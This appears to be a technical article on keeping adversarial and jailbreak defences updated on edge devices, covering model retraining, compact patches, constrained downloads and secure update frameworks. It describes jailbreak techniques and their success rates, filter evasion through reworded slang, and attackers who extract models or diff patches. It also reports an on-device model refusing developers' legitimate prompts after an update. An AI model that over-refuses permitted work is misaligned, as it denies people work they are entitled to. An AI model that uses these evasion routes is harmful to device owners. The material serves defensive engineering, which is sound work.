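The update raises robust accuracy from 40% to 60%, but the camera now misreads the picture its owner cares about most, the one of the man climbing the fence.

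Angioni and colleagues found the same thing in seven published CIFAR-10 classifiers, all trained to resist attacks. When they simulated updates by replacing one classifier with a more robust one, roughly 2% to 6% of the test images lost protection. In one such update, the attack's success rate fell only from 41.55% to 40.65%, because 126 of the 2,000 test images lost protection while 144 gained it.

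These were different models built by different researchers, and most vendors wouldn't update a product that way. Fine-tuning one model might change fewer answers, but it could change more if the model loses its protection against an old attack.

Something similar may happen with language models. A vendor would need to know whether any jailbreak recipe that failed against the old version works against the new one. The total numbers of working recipes for Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, for example, don't show this. The vendor would have to run the same requests on both versions and compare the answers one by one.

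### Training to prevent negative flips

Angioni and colleagues' method, robustness-congruent adversarial training, starts with a new model that is already more robust than the old one. It then trains this model a little further so that it copies the old version wherever the old version resisted attack. For each training image, the loss is

$$\max_{x'\in C(x)}\ \Big[\gamma\,\ell(f(x'),y)+\alpha\,D(f(x'),f^{\text{new}}(x'))+\beta\,\mathbb{1}[\hat y^{\text{old}}(x')=y]\,D(f(x'),f^{\text{old}}(x'))\Big]$$

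where $f$ is the model in training, $f^{\text{new}}$ is a fixed copy of the new model from before this extra training, and $f^{\text{old}}$ is the version already on the devices. $D$ is half the squared distance between two sets of scores.

The $\gamma$ term is ordinary adversarial training. The $\alpha$ term keeps the model close to the new version in general, so that it doesn't lose the improvement. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the old version classifies the altered image correctly and 0 otherwise, so the $\beta$ term copies the old version only where it was right. The three weights add up to 1.

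The method did little to prevent losses of protection. Angioni and colleagues tested it on ten model replacements, chosen partly because many images lost protection in the switch. On average, 4.93% of images lost protection when the researchers simply swapped the models and 4.75% when they added the extra training, a difference of about four images in a test of 2,000. In three of the ten cases, more images lost protection with the extra training than without it.

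Angioni and colleagues' method helped more on clean images, where negative flips fell by one percentage point on average and overall errors by 1.62 points. Attacks succeeded slightly more often, by 0.29 points on average. The researchers say their method only mitigates the problem, which seems fair.

The experiment is more useful as a warning about updating a model without using attacks in training. An older method does this to reduce negative flips on clean images. In one case, it cut errors on clean images from 12.89% to 5.35% but raised the attack success rate from 40.65% to 84.05%. A vendor could accidentally remove most of a model's protection with an update meant only to fix ordinary mistakes that customers had complained about, and nobody would notice unless they tested the model against attacks.

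### Tests before release

The vendor should test every update against every old attack, even when the update has nothing to do with security. In Dai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 sequence, the model fine-tuned only on the newest attack, recolouring, ended with 90.41% accuracy on clean images and 69.03% under that attack, but only 3.93% under the spatial attack. The first two results are good for that experiment, so a vendor that checked only those would have released the model.

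For attacks on images, the vendor should rerun the attack program on the new version, because a model can resist images saved from attacks on the old version and remain just as vulnerable to fresh ones. The saved images are still worth testing, since some attackers will reuse them. The vendor should report results for each attack as well as the union accuracy, because an average can be high even when protection against one attack has nearly disappeared. It should also compare each result with the best that any earlier version achieved, so that small losses don't build up unnoticed.

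The model needs a separate test on harmless inputs because protection often makes it less accurate on them. On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to the initial training reduced accuracy on clean images from 91.17% to 89.43%. With the same drop, a camera that processes 1,000 images a day would make about 17 more mistakes daily. Its owner would notice the mistakes long before noticing any improvement in security, and might turn off updates.

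To find negative flips, the vendor runs both versions on the same inputs and picks out those where only the new version fails. Some of these flips will be due to chance, because many attacks start from a random point and may miss a weakness on one run but find it on the next. Attacking the old version twice shows how many flips to expect from chance alone.

The vendor then has to decide which flips it can accept, since it probably can't avoid them all. Losing protection on a parked van may be tolerable if the camera gets better at recognising intruders. The vendor would be sensible to keep a separate list of inputs on which the model must never get worse, such as stop signs or people at a door. If none of 300 such inputs flips, the true flip rate for similar inputs is probably below 1%.

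None of these tests measures how the new version would do against someone trying to beat it. For that, the vendor needs attackers, human or automated, who know how the new defence works and can revise their attempts. They should attack the whole system, including any guard or second classifier, and should also try methods that don't use gradients, in case the update has hidden the gradient without fixing the weakness. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on published defences show how much difference such attackers can make.

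Such testing could continue indefinitely, but devices stay exposed to the new attack in the meantime. For a fleet of 100,000 cameras, each extra day of testing adds 100,000 device-days of exposure. Suppose an update removes protection against an old attack and the vendor releases a correction ten days later. If each camera takes as long to install the correction as it took to install the faulty update, the mistake adds a million device-days of exposure to the old attack. An extra day of testing is then worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-ten chance of catching such a mistake, assuming the two attacks are equally dangerous.

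Early tests are the most likely to catch a mistake, so the vendor should run the quick ones first. Rerunning known attacks on a small image classifier takes hours and would have caught the worst forgetting in these experiments. If the update fails, the vendor can release a temporary rule or a stricter threshold while it retrains the model, if it tests that change too.

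## Fitting the update to small and poorly connected devices

An update that takes a phone an hour to download can take a camera with a slow radio link more than a week. The device may also need enough storage for the old and new versions at once, and enough battery to finish the update. A vendor can often reduce these problems by sending a small fix that protects against part of the attack, instead of a larger one or ahead of it.

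### Forms of update

The sizes below are rough. The prefix and adapter sizes are for a language model with seven billion parameters, and the sizes in the last two rows are for a guard classifier with one billion.

| Form | Size | What it can fix | What it can't fix | What the device needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A few bytes | Attacks that already score higher than most harmless inputs | Attacks that the guard scores as harmless | A setting that the vendor can change remotely |
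| Rule file | About 10 KB | Exact wording or patterns | Reworded attacks | A program that applies the rules |
| Stored examples | Tens to hundreds of KB | Close variants of a known attack | Attacks unlike any stored example | A way to find similar examples, and room for them in the prompt |
| Learned prefix | 0.4–5 MB | A language model's response to a type of request | Image classifiers, which have no prompt | Software that can insert numbers ahead of the prompt |
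| Low-rank adapter | 5–80 MB | Broader changes in behaviour | Changes too complex for a small adapter | The exact model that the adapter was made for |
| Compressed difference | Tens to hundreds of MB | Anything that retraining can fix | Devices running a different old version | The exact old version, and space to rebuild the new one |
| Full weights | 500 MB | Anything that retraining can fix | Flaws outside the model | Space for a whole new model |

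### Rules and prompts

Apple ships some of its safety rules separately from its on-device language model, so it can change a rule without sending a new model. In 2025 the GitHub user BlueFalconHD published the override files containing these rules. The Hacker News commenter trebligdivad noticed that one file had many rules for avoiding the subject of death and others for capitalising Apple's brand names correctly.

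Another commenter pointed out that the file didn't seem to include "unalive", slang for killing that people use to get around filters. Apple could add it in one line, but people would then invent another word. The model or another safeguard might have dealt with the word, so the omission doesn't show that Apple's model would have written anything harmful.

A written prompt is about as small as a rule file and depends less on exact wording. Willison (2024), in *6th August 2024*, quotes a prompt that seems to come from Apple's filter for image requests. It tells a language model to label each request safe or unsafe and lists 12 kinds of unsafe content, including drugs, gore and weapons. Adding a thirteenth would take a few words, but those might not be enough for a small model to identify what to block.

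### Stored examples

A device can also show the model examples of an attack just before it answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, built a system that does this in three steps:

1. **Store.** The system starts with 50,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal.
2. **Add.** When someone identifies a new jailbreak, the developer applies it to other harmful requests and stores the results with refusals. The main tests used 100 of these examples for each new jailbreak.
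3. **Retrieve.** For each user prompt, a retrieval model finds the most similar stored examples, and the system puts a few of them in front of the prompt.

The tests used three models with seven or eight billion parameters. On average, the stored examples cut the success rate of Skeleton Key from 53.4% to 20.4% and that of ReNeLLM from 58.3% to 9.7%. Requests translated into Marathi succeeded 13.3% of the time without the defence and never with it. The results varied a lot between models, and Skeleton Key still worked 32.6% of the time on Qwen2.5 with the defence.

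The update can be very small. For Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, the retrieval model found the right examples nearly every time once the store held 8 to 16 of them. If each example takes up 2 KB, 16 take up 32 KB.

The retrieval model is the problem for an edge device because it needed 29.0 GB of graphics memory, almost as much as the protected model. It also increased the time for one set of test questions from 48.9 seconds to 74.1 with two examples per prompt and 81.4 with four. Two examples protected almost as well as four, with an average attack success rate of 18.5% compared with 16.2%, so two would be the better choice on a phone. The vendor would also need a much smaller retrieval model and would have to check that it still finds the right examples.

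### A learned prefix

A language model converts each piece of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. A vendor can put extra lists in front of the prompt's lists and set their values by training. This learned prefix acts like a protective prompt, but isn't limited to what words can express.

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, trained prefixes of 50 lists to make models behave more like safer ones. The prefix first learns to make the old model reproduce the safer model's answers. It then trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, where $y_w$ is the safer model's answer and $y_l$ is the old model's. Let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the old model gives answer $y$, and $\pi_P(y\mid x)$ the probability with the prefix. The second stage minimises

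$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta r}},\qquad r=\log\frac{\pi_P(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_P(y_l\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The value of $r$ rises as the prefix makes the safer answer more likely or the unsafe one less likely, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training responds. The model's own weights stay the same.

For Llama-2-7B, training took about 1.7 hours of GPU time and produced a 4.71 MB file, compared with 13.04 GB for the full model. The prefix contains 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers, which take up about 0.4 MB at 16 bits each. Most of the file must therefore hold something else, so a vendor could probably make it much smaller.

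In a test with 320 harmful requests, the prefix cut the attack success rate on three models from 68–70% to zero, while a written safety instruction reduced it only to 28–57%. But Arif and colleagues had deliberately made the models vulnerable by training them to follow ordinary instructions without training them to refuse harmful ones. They also didn't report how often these prefixes made the models refuse harmless requests, and a prefix that made a model refuse everything would also have cut the attack success rate to zero.

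The prefixes also resisted three kinds of jailbreak completely, but these tests were fairly easy because the attack that revises its prompts had only five attempts per request. The attackers who broke other published defences had far larger budgets.

Prefixes are harder to use when a vendor has several problems to fix. Arif and colleagues first trained one to reduce toxic language, which cut the share of test prompts that produced a toxic answer from 100% to 43%. They then tried three ways of adding a fix for gender bias:

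| Way of adding the second fix | Prompts with a toxic answer |
|---|---|
| Average two separately trained prefixes | 100% |
| Train a second prefix to go after the first | 83% |
| Train the first prefix further, with old examples mixed in | 58% |

After a third fix, which addressed harmful requests, the share was 85% when one prefix was trained further and 93% when each problem had its own prefix. The paper concludes that a vendor can combine prefixes simply by joining them, but these results suggest otherwise. A vendor would do better to keep retraining one prefix with plenty of old examples and to retest every earlier fix before release.

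### Low-rank adapters

An adapter changes the calculations inside the model. If $W$ is a table of weights with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, a low-rank adapter replaces it with

$$W'=W+BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$ is the adapter's rank. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

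Arif and colleagues compared prefixes with adapters for reducing toxic language in Llama-2-7B. The file sizes here assume 16 bits per number and nothing else in the file.

| Update | Numbers to send | Size | Reduction in toxicity | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 0.2 million | 0.4 MB | 69% | 2.5% |
| Rank-1 adapter | 2.5 million | 5 MB | 69% | 22.5% |
| Rank-16 adapter | 40 million | 80 MB | 73% | 24% |

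For a phone, the running time may matter more than the download because it affects every request and probably uses more battery. The device could avoid most of the slowdown by adding $BA$ to the original weights once, during installation. It would then have to round the new weights to fit its storage format, which might remove part of the fix.

A prefix or adapter works only with the model it was made for, so a vendor with five models needs five versions. But the safer model that supplies the training answers can come from a different family. Arif and colleagues used answers from Aya-23 to train prefixes for Llama-2 and Llama-3, and these worked as well as or better than prefixes trained on answers from models in the same family.

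### Full weights, or only the difference

Sometimes the vendor has to replace the weights themselves, for example after retraining an image classifier. In *Understanding Apple's On-Device and Server Foundation Models release* (2024), Trail of Bits expected Apple to keep retraining its on-device language model and send new versions to users. That model has about three billion parameters, and a user in the Apple forum post *Can I delete two cryptex files associated with Apple Intelligence* lists a 1.5 GB file for it, or about four bits per parameter.

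If the device still has the old version, the vendor can send only what has changed. How much this saves depends partly on quantisation, which rounds the weights so that each takes up fewer bits. Suppose the device stores weights in steps of 0.1. If retraining changes a weight from 0.34 to 0.31, both values round to 0.3 and the vendor doesn't need to send anything for that weight. If the weight rises to 0.36 instead, it rounds to 0.4 and the vendor has to send the change.

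Suppose that retraining alters a share $p$ of the stored values in a guard with one billion four-bit weights. The difference file must record which values changed and which of the 15 other possible values each one now has. If the changes are scattered at random, it needs up to

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)+p\log_2 15$$

bits per weight with ideal compression. With 2% of the values changed, that is 0.22 bits per weight, or about 27 MB for the whole guard instead of 500 MB. With half of them changed, the file is about 370 MB.

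Rounding the weights to shrink the update can also remove the fix. If the fix depends on many tiny changes to the weights, rounding may erase most of them, so the vendor has to test the rounded model as well as the original.

A difference file also works only on the old version it was made from. A camera that has missed three updates needs all three difference files, applied in order, or the full weights.

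### Download times

A file of $S$ bytes takes $8S/(Rd)$ seconds to send, where $R$ is the connection speed in bits per second and $d$ is the fraction of time the transmitter may send. Some licence-free radio bands in Europe limit a transmitter to sending 1% of the time, which multiplies download times by 100.

| Update | 1 Mbit/s | 5 kbit/s | 5 kbit/s with a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 KB rule file | 0.08 seconds | 16 seconds | 27 minutes |
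| 10 MB adapter | 80 seconds | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |
| 500 MB guard | 67 minutes | 9.3 days | 2.5 years |

Actual downloads take longer because the connection also carries addresses, error checks and other traffic. Arif and colleagues used a similar calculation to estimate that their prefix downloads in less than a second at 100 Mbit/s. At 5 kbit/s, the same file would take about two hours.

The 1% limit can make even a rule file slow to deliver if one base station serves many devices. Sending the file to 1,000 cameras one at a time takes 16,000 seconds of transmission, which the station would have to spread over 18.5 days. If it broadcasts the file to all of them at once, each camera can have it in 27 minutes. Cameras that miss part of the broadcast can then request the missing pieces.

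A device that is online only briefly also needs to be able to resume large downloads. If it connects for ten minutes a day at 1 Mbit/s, it can download 75 MB daily. It would receive the adapter on the first day and, if it can resume a partial download, the guard on the seventh. If it has to start again each time, it will never finish downloading the guard.

The vendor can send the rule first and the larger guard update afterwards. If 10,000 cameras each have a 5 kbit/s connection, waiting for the guard adds about 93,000 device-days of exposure. The rule would protect them against the exact attack within seconds, although an attacker who rewords it may still get through until the guard arrives.

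A technician could bring the update to an unconnected device on a memory card, but the software may still need to go online. SecuRing's *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* explains that if an app's model uses Apple's encryption, the device downloads the key when the app first starts. Without the key, the device can't run the model, even if it already has the file.

### Storage, power cuts and batteries

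Most small devices store their software in flash memory, which they can rewrite only after erasing a whole block. Changing a few bytes may therefore require copying, erasing and rewriting thousands. Erasing also wears blocks out, but updates are rarely frequent enough for this to matter. A block that survives 10,000 erasures would last about 192 years if a weekly update erased it once each time.

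Space is usually a bigger problem. If the device overwrites its only copy of the guard and loses power halfway through, it may have no working guard when it restarts. A safer installation takes four steps:

1. The device writes the new version to a separate area and leaves the old one alone.
2. It checks that the file is complete and that the vendor signed it.
3. It changes a small marker that tells it which version to start.
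4. It restarts, and keeps the old version until the new one has run successfully.

If the power fails before the third step, the device starts the old version, and if it fails afterwards, the device starts the new one. The marker is small enough for the device to change in a single operation, so a power cut can't leave it half written.

Keeping two full copies of a 500 MB guard takes 1 GB. A device that uses adapters can keep one copy of the guard and two 10 MB adapters, which take up 520 MB in total. Owners are unlikely to welcome a second full copy. One Apple user's four model files already occupied 6.2 GB, and the user wanted to delete them because they had no interest in the features.

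Downloading also uses energy, equal to the radio's power multiplied by the time it is on. Suppose a camera has a 10 watt-hour battery and a receiver that draws 0.03 watts. At 5 kbit/s, downloading the 500 MB guard would use about two-thirds of the battery. The adapter would use a little over 1%, and the rule file almost nothing. A vendor might therefore have to wait to send the guard until someone next replaces or charges the battery.

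### Different chips and different behaviour

A vendor can't always send the same file to every device. Some chips work with four-bit weights and others need eight, and chips may also round or group the weights differently. The vendor therefore has to convert the retrained model for each type of chip. Apple may do this, since the name of its 1.5 GB language-model file includes "H14G", which looks like a chip code.

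Each converted version needs its own tests because rounding changes the scores slightly. If the guard's threshold is 0.71, a harmless prompt that scored 0.70 in the data centre might score 0.72 on a phone and be blocked. An altered image that narrowly failed to fool the original model might fool the rounded one. The vendor should therefore rerun the attacks and reset the threshold for every type of chip, preferably using real devices.

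Updating a shared model can also change how other companies' apps behave. Apple (2025) gave app developers direct access to its on-device language model. In a developer forum thread called *Foundation Models*, the developer of a journaling app complained that the iOS 27 beta made the model refuse legitimate prompts, although the same app had worked without problems on iOS 26.

Developers reported a similar problem in *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update*. The 26.4 update contained Apple's fix for the weakness RSAC had found, but the timing alone doesn't show that the fix caused the refusals. One poster blamed the safety classifier, partly because about 80% of refused prompts worked after a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. That could equally mean that the language model itself had changed.

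These complaints come from individual developers and don't measure how often the model refuses. False positives can weaken security if developers turn off a safeguard in response. In another thread, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, someone who appears to work for Apple apologised for the false positives and said the company was working to reduce them. The poster suggested that developers meanwhile use a setting that turns the guardrails off for tasks such as summarising news articles.

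### Training on the devices

Devices can also build part of the update themselves. In federated learning, each device trains a shared model on its own data and sends the changed weights to a server, which averages the changes from many devices and sends out a new model for the next round. The images stay on the devices, so this is more private than collecting them in a data centre.

Adversarial training is demanding for a small device because it has to search for a damaging version of every image, but leaving it to the more powerful devices makes the model less robust. *FADE* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) simulated 100 devices training a classifier on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 33.27% when all of them used adversarial training, and fell to 19.22% when only 20 did and the rest trained normally.

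FADE splits the model into modules of neighbouring layers. A weak device trains only one module per round, and a small extra classifier at the end of the module measures how well that module is doing. The server then averages each layer over the devices that trained it. Splitting the model in two reduced the memory requirement by more than 40%, and splitting it in four by more than 70%. The number of calculations fell by 50–75%.

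An attack on the image also changes the features that one module passes to the next, so each module has to withstand changes in its input. Tang and colleagues calculated how large those changes could be. Suppose training has ensured that an attack raises the loss of module $m$'s extra classifier by at most $c_m$. Let $g_m$ be the slope of that loss at the original features, and suppose the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least $\mu_m$. Moving the features by a distance $s$ must then raise the loss by at least $\tfrac12\mu_m s^2-g_m s$. Since the rise can't exceed $c_m$,

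$$s\le\frac{g_m+\sqrt{g_m^2+2\mu_m c_m}}{\mu_m}.$$

If every later module can withstand changes of this size, the whole model is robust. But this guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the experiments, because their extra classifiers were linear. Some changes to the features don't alter a linear classifier's scores, so the loss doesn't curve upwards in those directions, as the guarantee requires. The experimental results are therefore the better evidence.

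In one experiment, 20% of the devices trained the whole model and the rest, which were weaker, trained half of it at a time. Robust accuracy was 32.22%, almost as high as when every device trained the full model. It was 29.33% when the weaker devices trained a quarter at a time.

Tang and colleagues estimated memory use from the number of weights a device had to load and didn't time the training on real phones or cameras. Training also keeps intermediate results in memory, which can take more space than the weights, so the actual savings may differ.

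Even if the training fits on the device, the transfers may be too slow for an urgent fix. A device that sends and receives a whole 10 MB model in each of 30 training rounds transfers 600 MB, which takes about 11 days at 5 kbit/s. Downloading one finished model at the same speed takes 4.4 hours.

Building the update centrally is usually the better choice, partly because the vendor can generate the attack on its own images, test one finished model and check every training example. With federated training, an attacker who controls some of the devices can send back harmful changes, and the vendor can't inspect the images that produced them. On-device training makes more sense for gradual improvement when the images are private and differ a lot between devices.

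### Sending doubtful inputs to a server

A device could instead send difficult cases to a server that always runs the latest defence. Willison describes a similar arrangement that Apple already uses for ordinary requests, in which the device checks whether it can process a request itself and can pass it to Apple's servers if not. A vendor could use the same approach for inputs that score close to the guard's threshold, rather than for requests that exceed the device's capabilities.

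The server would protect against a new attack as soon as the vendor updated it, but only if the device sent the attack there. An altered image that the device's old model misreads with high confidence would never reach the server. A rule for sending anything that resembles the new attack would be safer than relying on the model's confidence, and would require only a very small update to the device.

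This works well for a phone with a good connection but poorly for a remote camera. At 5 kbit/s, a 100 KB image takes 160 seconds to upload, so a visitor could wait that long for the door to open. If the camera is allowed to transmit only 1% of the time, it could send only five such images a day.

The vendor also has to decide what the device should do with doubtful inputs when it can't reach the server. If the device accepts them, an attacker can block the connection and then present an adversarial input. If it rejects them, an internet failure could lock the owner out. A door lock should probably ask for a PIN, while a wildlife camera can save the picture and check it later.

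## Attackers who tamper with updates or study a captured device

An attacker who controls a device's network connection can cut the device off or answer its update requests in the vendor's place. A digital signature stops the attacker from forging an update, but not from sending an old one that the vendor signed.

Suppose a camera vendor releases version 12 of its defence because someone has found an altered image that gets past version 11. An attacker who saved a copy of version 11 then sends it to a camera that has version 12. The signature is genuine, since the vendor signed that file and nobody has changed it. If the camera checks only the signature, it installs version 11 and the altered image works again.

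### Attacks that use genuine files

The Update Framework is a public specification for protecting software updates. Work on it began in 2009 and built on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular programs for installing software on Linux. The Update Framework's *Security* page defines several attacks, three of which need no forged signature:

- In a **rollback attack**, the attacker sends files older than those the device has already seen.
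- In a **freeze attack**, the attacker keeps sending files that the device already has, so it never learns that newer ones exist.
- In a **mix-and-match attack**, the attacker combines files that the vendor never offered together.

An attacker can weaken a guard by combining genuine files from different versions. For example, the retrained guard needed its threshold raised from 0.5 to 0.71. If an attacker gets a device to use the old weights with the new threshold, the guard lets through every attack that the old weights score between 0.5 and 0.71, all of which it used to block.

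### Four roles and their checks

The Update Framework divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys. Three of the roles sign hashes or version numbers of other files. A hash is a short value calculated from a file, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same hash.

| Role | What it signs | Where the vendor keeps the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that devices should trust for every role | Offline |
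| Targets | The size and hash of each file that devices may install | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | Offline |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the current snapshot | Online, because a program renews the signature often |

When a camera looks for an update, it goes through the roles in a fixed order:

1. **Root.** It downloads any newer key lists, one at a time. Each must carry enough signatures from the old keys and enough from the new ones, and its number must be exactly one higher than the last.
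2. **Timestamp.** It rejects a timestamp file that has expired or has a lower version number than the one it stored last time.
3. **Snapshot.** The snapshot must match the hash in the timestamp file. No targets list may have a lower version number than before or have disappeared.
4. **Targets.** The targets list must match the version number in the snapshot.
5. **File.** The camera downloads the update, stopping if it exceeds the signed size, and checks its hash.

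It also checks the signatures and expiry dates of the snapshot and the targets list. Together, these steps stop the attacks as follows:

| Attack | What the attacker sends | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | All of March's signed files | The timestamp file has a lower version number than the stored one |
| Freeze | Last week's signed files, again and again | The timestamp file expires |
| Mix-and-match | An old targets list with the new snapshot | The version numbers don't match |
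| Forged update | The attacker's own model | The attacker has no targets keys |
| Endless download | A file that never finishes | The camera stops at the signed size |

The framework delivers files without installing them, so the vendor still has to make sure that the device switches to the new weights and threshold together. If an attacker blocks every connection, the framework can't force an update through and only ensures that the device detects the blockage.

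Each role can require signatures from several keys. Suppose a thief has a 2% chance of stealing any one key in a year. If the vendor requires signatures from two of three keys, the thief has about a 0.12% chance of stealing enough of them that year. This assumes that the thefts are independent, which they wouldn't be if all three keys were in the same safe.

The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it is online. A thief with only that key could keep renewing an old timestamp, which would prolong a freeze until the snapshot or targets list expires, but couldn't get a device to accept a new model.

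Offline keys are safer but slow down an urgent fix, because someone has to fetch them. The Update Framework lets the targets role delegate some of its authority, so a vendor could let a small on-call team sign rule files while changes to model weights still need more senior approval. The team could then release a rule at the weekend, and anyone who stole the team's keys couldn't replace the model.

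A thief with the right keys could also mount a fast-forward attack by signing a file numbered 999,999. Devices that accepted it would then reject the vendor's version 13 as a rollback. The framework fixes this by having devices delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files and start counting again when the vendor replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys.

Vendors can easily get these checks wrong. According to Cybersecurity Help, The Update Framework's own implementation in the Go programming language did not properly check for rollbacks in any role except root, so a remote attacker could force devices to install old versions. A vendor should replay its own old updates to a test device before relying on the protection.

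### Cars and small devices

Uptane applies the same roles to cars. A modern car contains dozens of small computers called electronic control units (ECUs), often from different suppliers. Uptane considers threats ranging from reading or blocking an update to controlling an ECU or the whole vehicle.

The main addition is a second server. One server holds every approved file and uses offline keys. The other, called the director, records what each car has installed and selects what it should install next. The director needs online keys because it responds to each car individually. An ECU with enough computing power installs a file only if both servers' signed lists agree, so a thief with the director's keys could choose among approved files but not add new ones. Simpler ECUs check only the director's list and rely on the car's main update computer to check the rest.

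Many small devices can't process several signed lists. The IETF, an internet standards body, designed a simpler system for them called SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things). SUIT uses a signed manifest, which describes the update and how to install it. Moran (2021), in *IoT Firmware Update Architecture*, notes that a manifest can also protect configuration data, so a vendor could use one for a threshold or rule file as well as a complete firmware image.

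RFC 9124, which the IETF published in 2022, lists what a manifest can contain. Several of the entries solve problems that arise with adversarial defences.

| Entry in the manifest | Use in a defence update |
|---|---|
| Sequence number | The device refuses a manifest with a lower number than one it has stored |
| Vendor and device class | A camera doesn't install weights converted for another chip |
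| Hash of the required old version | A device applies a difference file only to the version it was made from |
| Dependencies | New weights can require the manifest for the matching threshold |
| Installation instructions | The device can wait until 2 a.m. or ask its owner first |
| Expiry time | A device with a reliable clock refuses an outdated manifest |

The sequence number belongs to the manifest rather than to the software. If version 12 is faulty, the vendor can sign a new manifest for version 11 with a higher number, and devices will accept it. They will still reject the original manifest for version 11 if an attacker replays it.

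A device can also require two signatures on an update, one from the developer and one from the organisation that operates the device. A hospital might want this so that a vendor can't change a medical camera without the hospital's approval. However, the time the hospital takes to approve an update adds to the exposure window.

Moran includes a status tracker, which records which devices have installed an update. A vendor needs this record to measure exposure, and a camera that stops reporting may be under a freeze attack. But an attacker on the network can also change or block status reports, so the vendor shouldn't trust a report that the device hasn't signed.

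The exact file format took longer to settle. The IESG, which approves IETF standards, approved draft 33 as a proposed standard. In June 2026, *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) was still a draft, numbered 37.

### Devices without a reliable clock

A device can detect a rollback by comparing version numbers, but it needs to know the date to detect a freeze. Many cheap devices lose track of the time when their battery runs out, and an attacker on the network may be able to give them the wrong time.

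A rollback check protects a device less well after a long time offline. Suppose a camera has been in a warehouse for a year with version 5, and the latest version is 12. An attacker sends it version 8, which has a known weakness. The update passes the rollback check because it is newer than version 5. RFC 9124 describes this attack and offers a different remedy depending on who the attacker is. If the attacker is on the network, the device can show the owner the update's expiry date and request confirmation, since most owners know the current date. If the attacker is the owner, the device has to check with a trusted server instead.

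The server's answer must also be fresh, or the attacker could replay an old one. The device can send a random number and require the server to sign it together with the current time, so the attacker can't have recorded the right answer in advance.

Without a connection, the device can at least store the latest signing date it has read and reject any earlier time. This would prevent someone from setting a camera's clock back to March after it has installed June's update. It doesn't help the camera from the warehouse, whose stored date is a year old.

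A 10 MB adapter can take 18.5 days to reach a camera on the most restricted radio link, so a seven-day timestamp would expire during the download. The Update Framework avoids this by having the device record the time when an update starts and use that time for every expiry check in the update.

A technician who brings updates on a memory card may also arrive after the files have expired. For such sites, the vendor could sign files that last longer, perhaps 60 days, but an attacker could then use those files to hide a newer fix for up to 60 days.

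### What to do when a defence expires

Expiry is useful only if the vendor keeps renewing the signatures. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from Sigstore, a project that helps developers sign software, calls these regular renewals "by far the most controversial part" of The Update Framework, because they address a fairly narrow threat. They can also cause false alarms. If timestamps last seven days and the vendor's signing server is down for eight, the whole fleet will report an attack.

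The threat may be broader for adversarial defences, because an attacker who has a working altered image gains from every extra week that a camera goes without the fix, and blocking a connection takes little skill. A seven-day timestamp limits how long the camera can go without detecting a problem. A one-day timestamp would be stricter, but most vendors would probably have more trouble with their own outages than with attackers.

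When the timestamp expires, the device can't confirm that it has the latest defence, but the installed defence may still work. The Update Framework doesn't require the device to switch that defence off, so whoever builds the update system decides whether it should.

After the expiry, a device should give up only the functions in which a missed attack would do the most harm. Switching everything off would let an attacker disable the device by blocking its connection for a week, and ignoring the expiry would leave the owner unaware of the freeze. A browser assistant could still summarise web pages but ask before making any purchase. A car could still display speed limits that its camera reads but leave the speed to the driver. The device should also tell its owner why it is doing less, or the owner will assume that it is broken.

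The vendor may also have gone out of business or stopped supporting the device. RFC 9124 therefore recommends that the last firmware have no expiry time. The vendor should also announce the end of support in a signed message. Without one, the device can't tell whether updates stopped because support ended or because its connection is blocked.

### One extracted model works against the whole fleet

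RFC 9124 covers attacks on the delivery of updates and excludes attackers who have physical access to the device. An attacker who owns a device can tamper with it without going through the network. For example, if the device keeps the old version as a spare, the attacker may be able to make it start that version by changing the marker that selects which one runs.

An attacker who owns a door camera can extract its model, calculate an altered image that fools it, and then use that image at a stranger's door. This works because every camera of that type has the same model. Weakening their own camera is less useful to the attacker, although someone who wants to jailbreak a language model on their own phone might benefit from weakening its defences.

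Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, call this a cross-node attack. They used one copy of a model to make altered images, then measured how many failed to fool the other devices. When every device had the same adversarially trained model, none failed. With a defence that adds randomness inside the model, at most 5.19% failed, and only 0.78% did when the attacker could try ten times.

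The zero for adversarial training is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the researchers apparently counted only images that had already fooled the first copy, and any such image must also fool an identical second copy. Adversarial training may still have made such images harder to find. But once an attacker finds one, it works on the whole fleet.

Encryption stops other people from studying an update on its way to the device, and RFC 9124 requires the manifest format to support it. But the device has to decrypt the model to run it, and a skilled owner may be able to copy it then. Special hardware can make copying harder, but it raises the device's price.

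### What a fix reveals

An attacker who owns a device also receives every update, and can study what it fixes while slower devices are still exposed.

Stored examples may reveal more than readable rules, such as those in Apple's override files, because each example could be an attack that works on an unpatched device. If an update retrains the weights, an attacker who has both versions can look for inputs that produce different outputs in each. This takes no unusual technique, since the vendor makes the same comparison when it looks for negative flips.

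The vendor could send the update encrypted and release the key once the slowest devices have downloaded it. A 32-byte key takes about five seconds to reach a camera that needed 18.5 days to download the adapter. All the cameras could then install the fix at nearly the same time, before attackers could study it.

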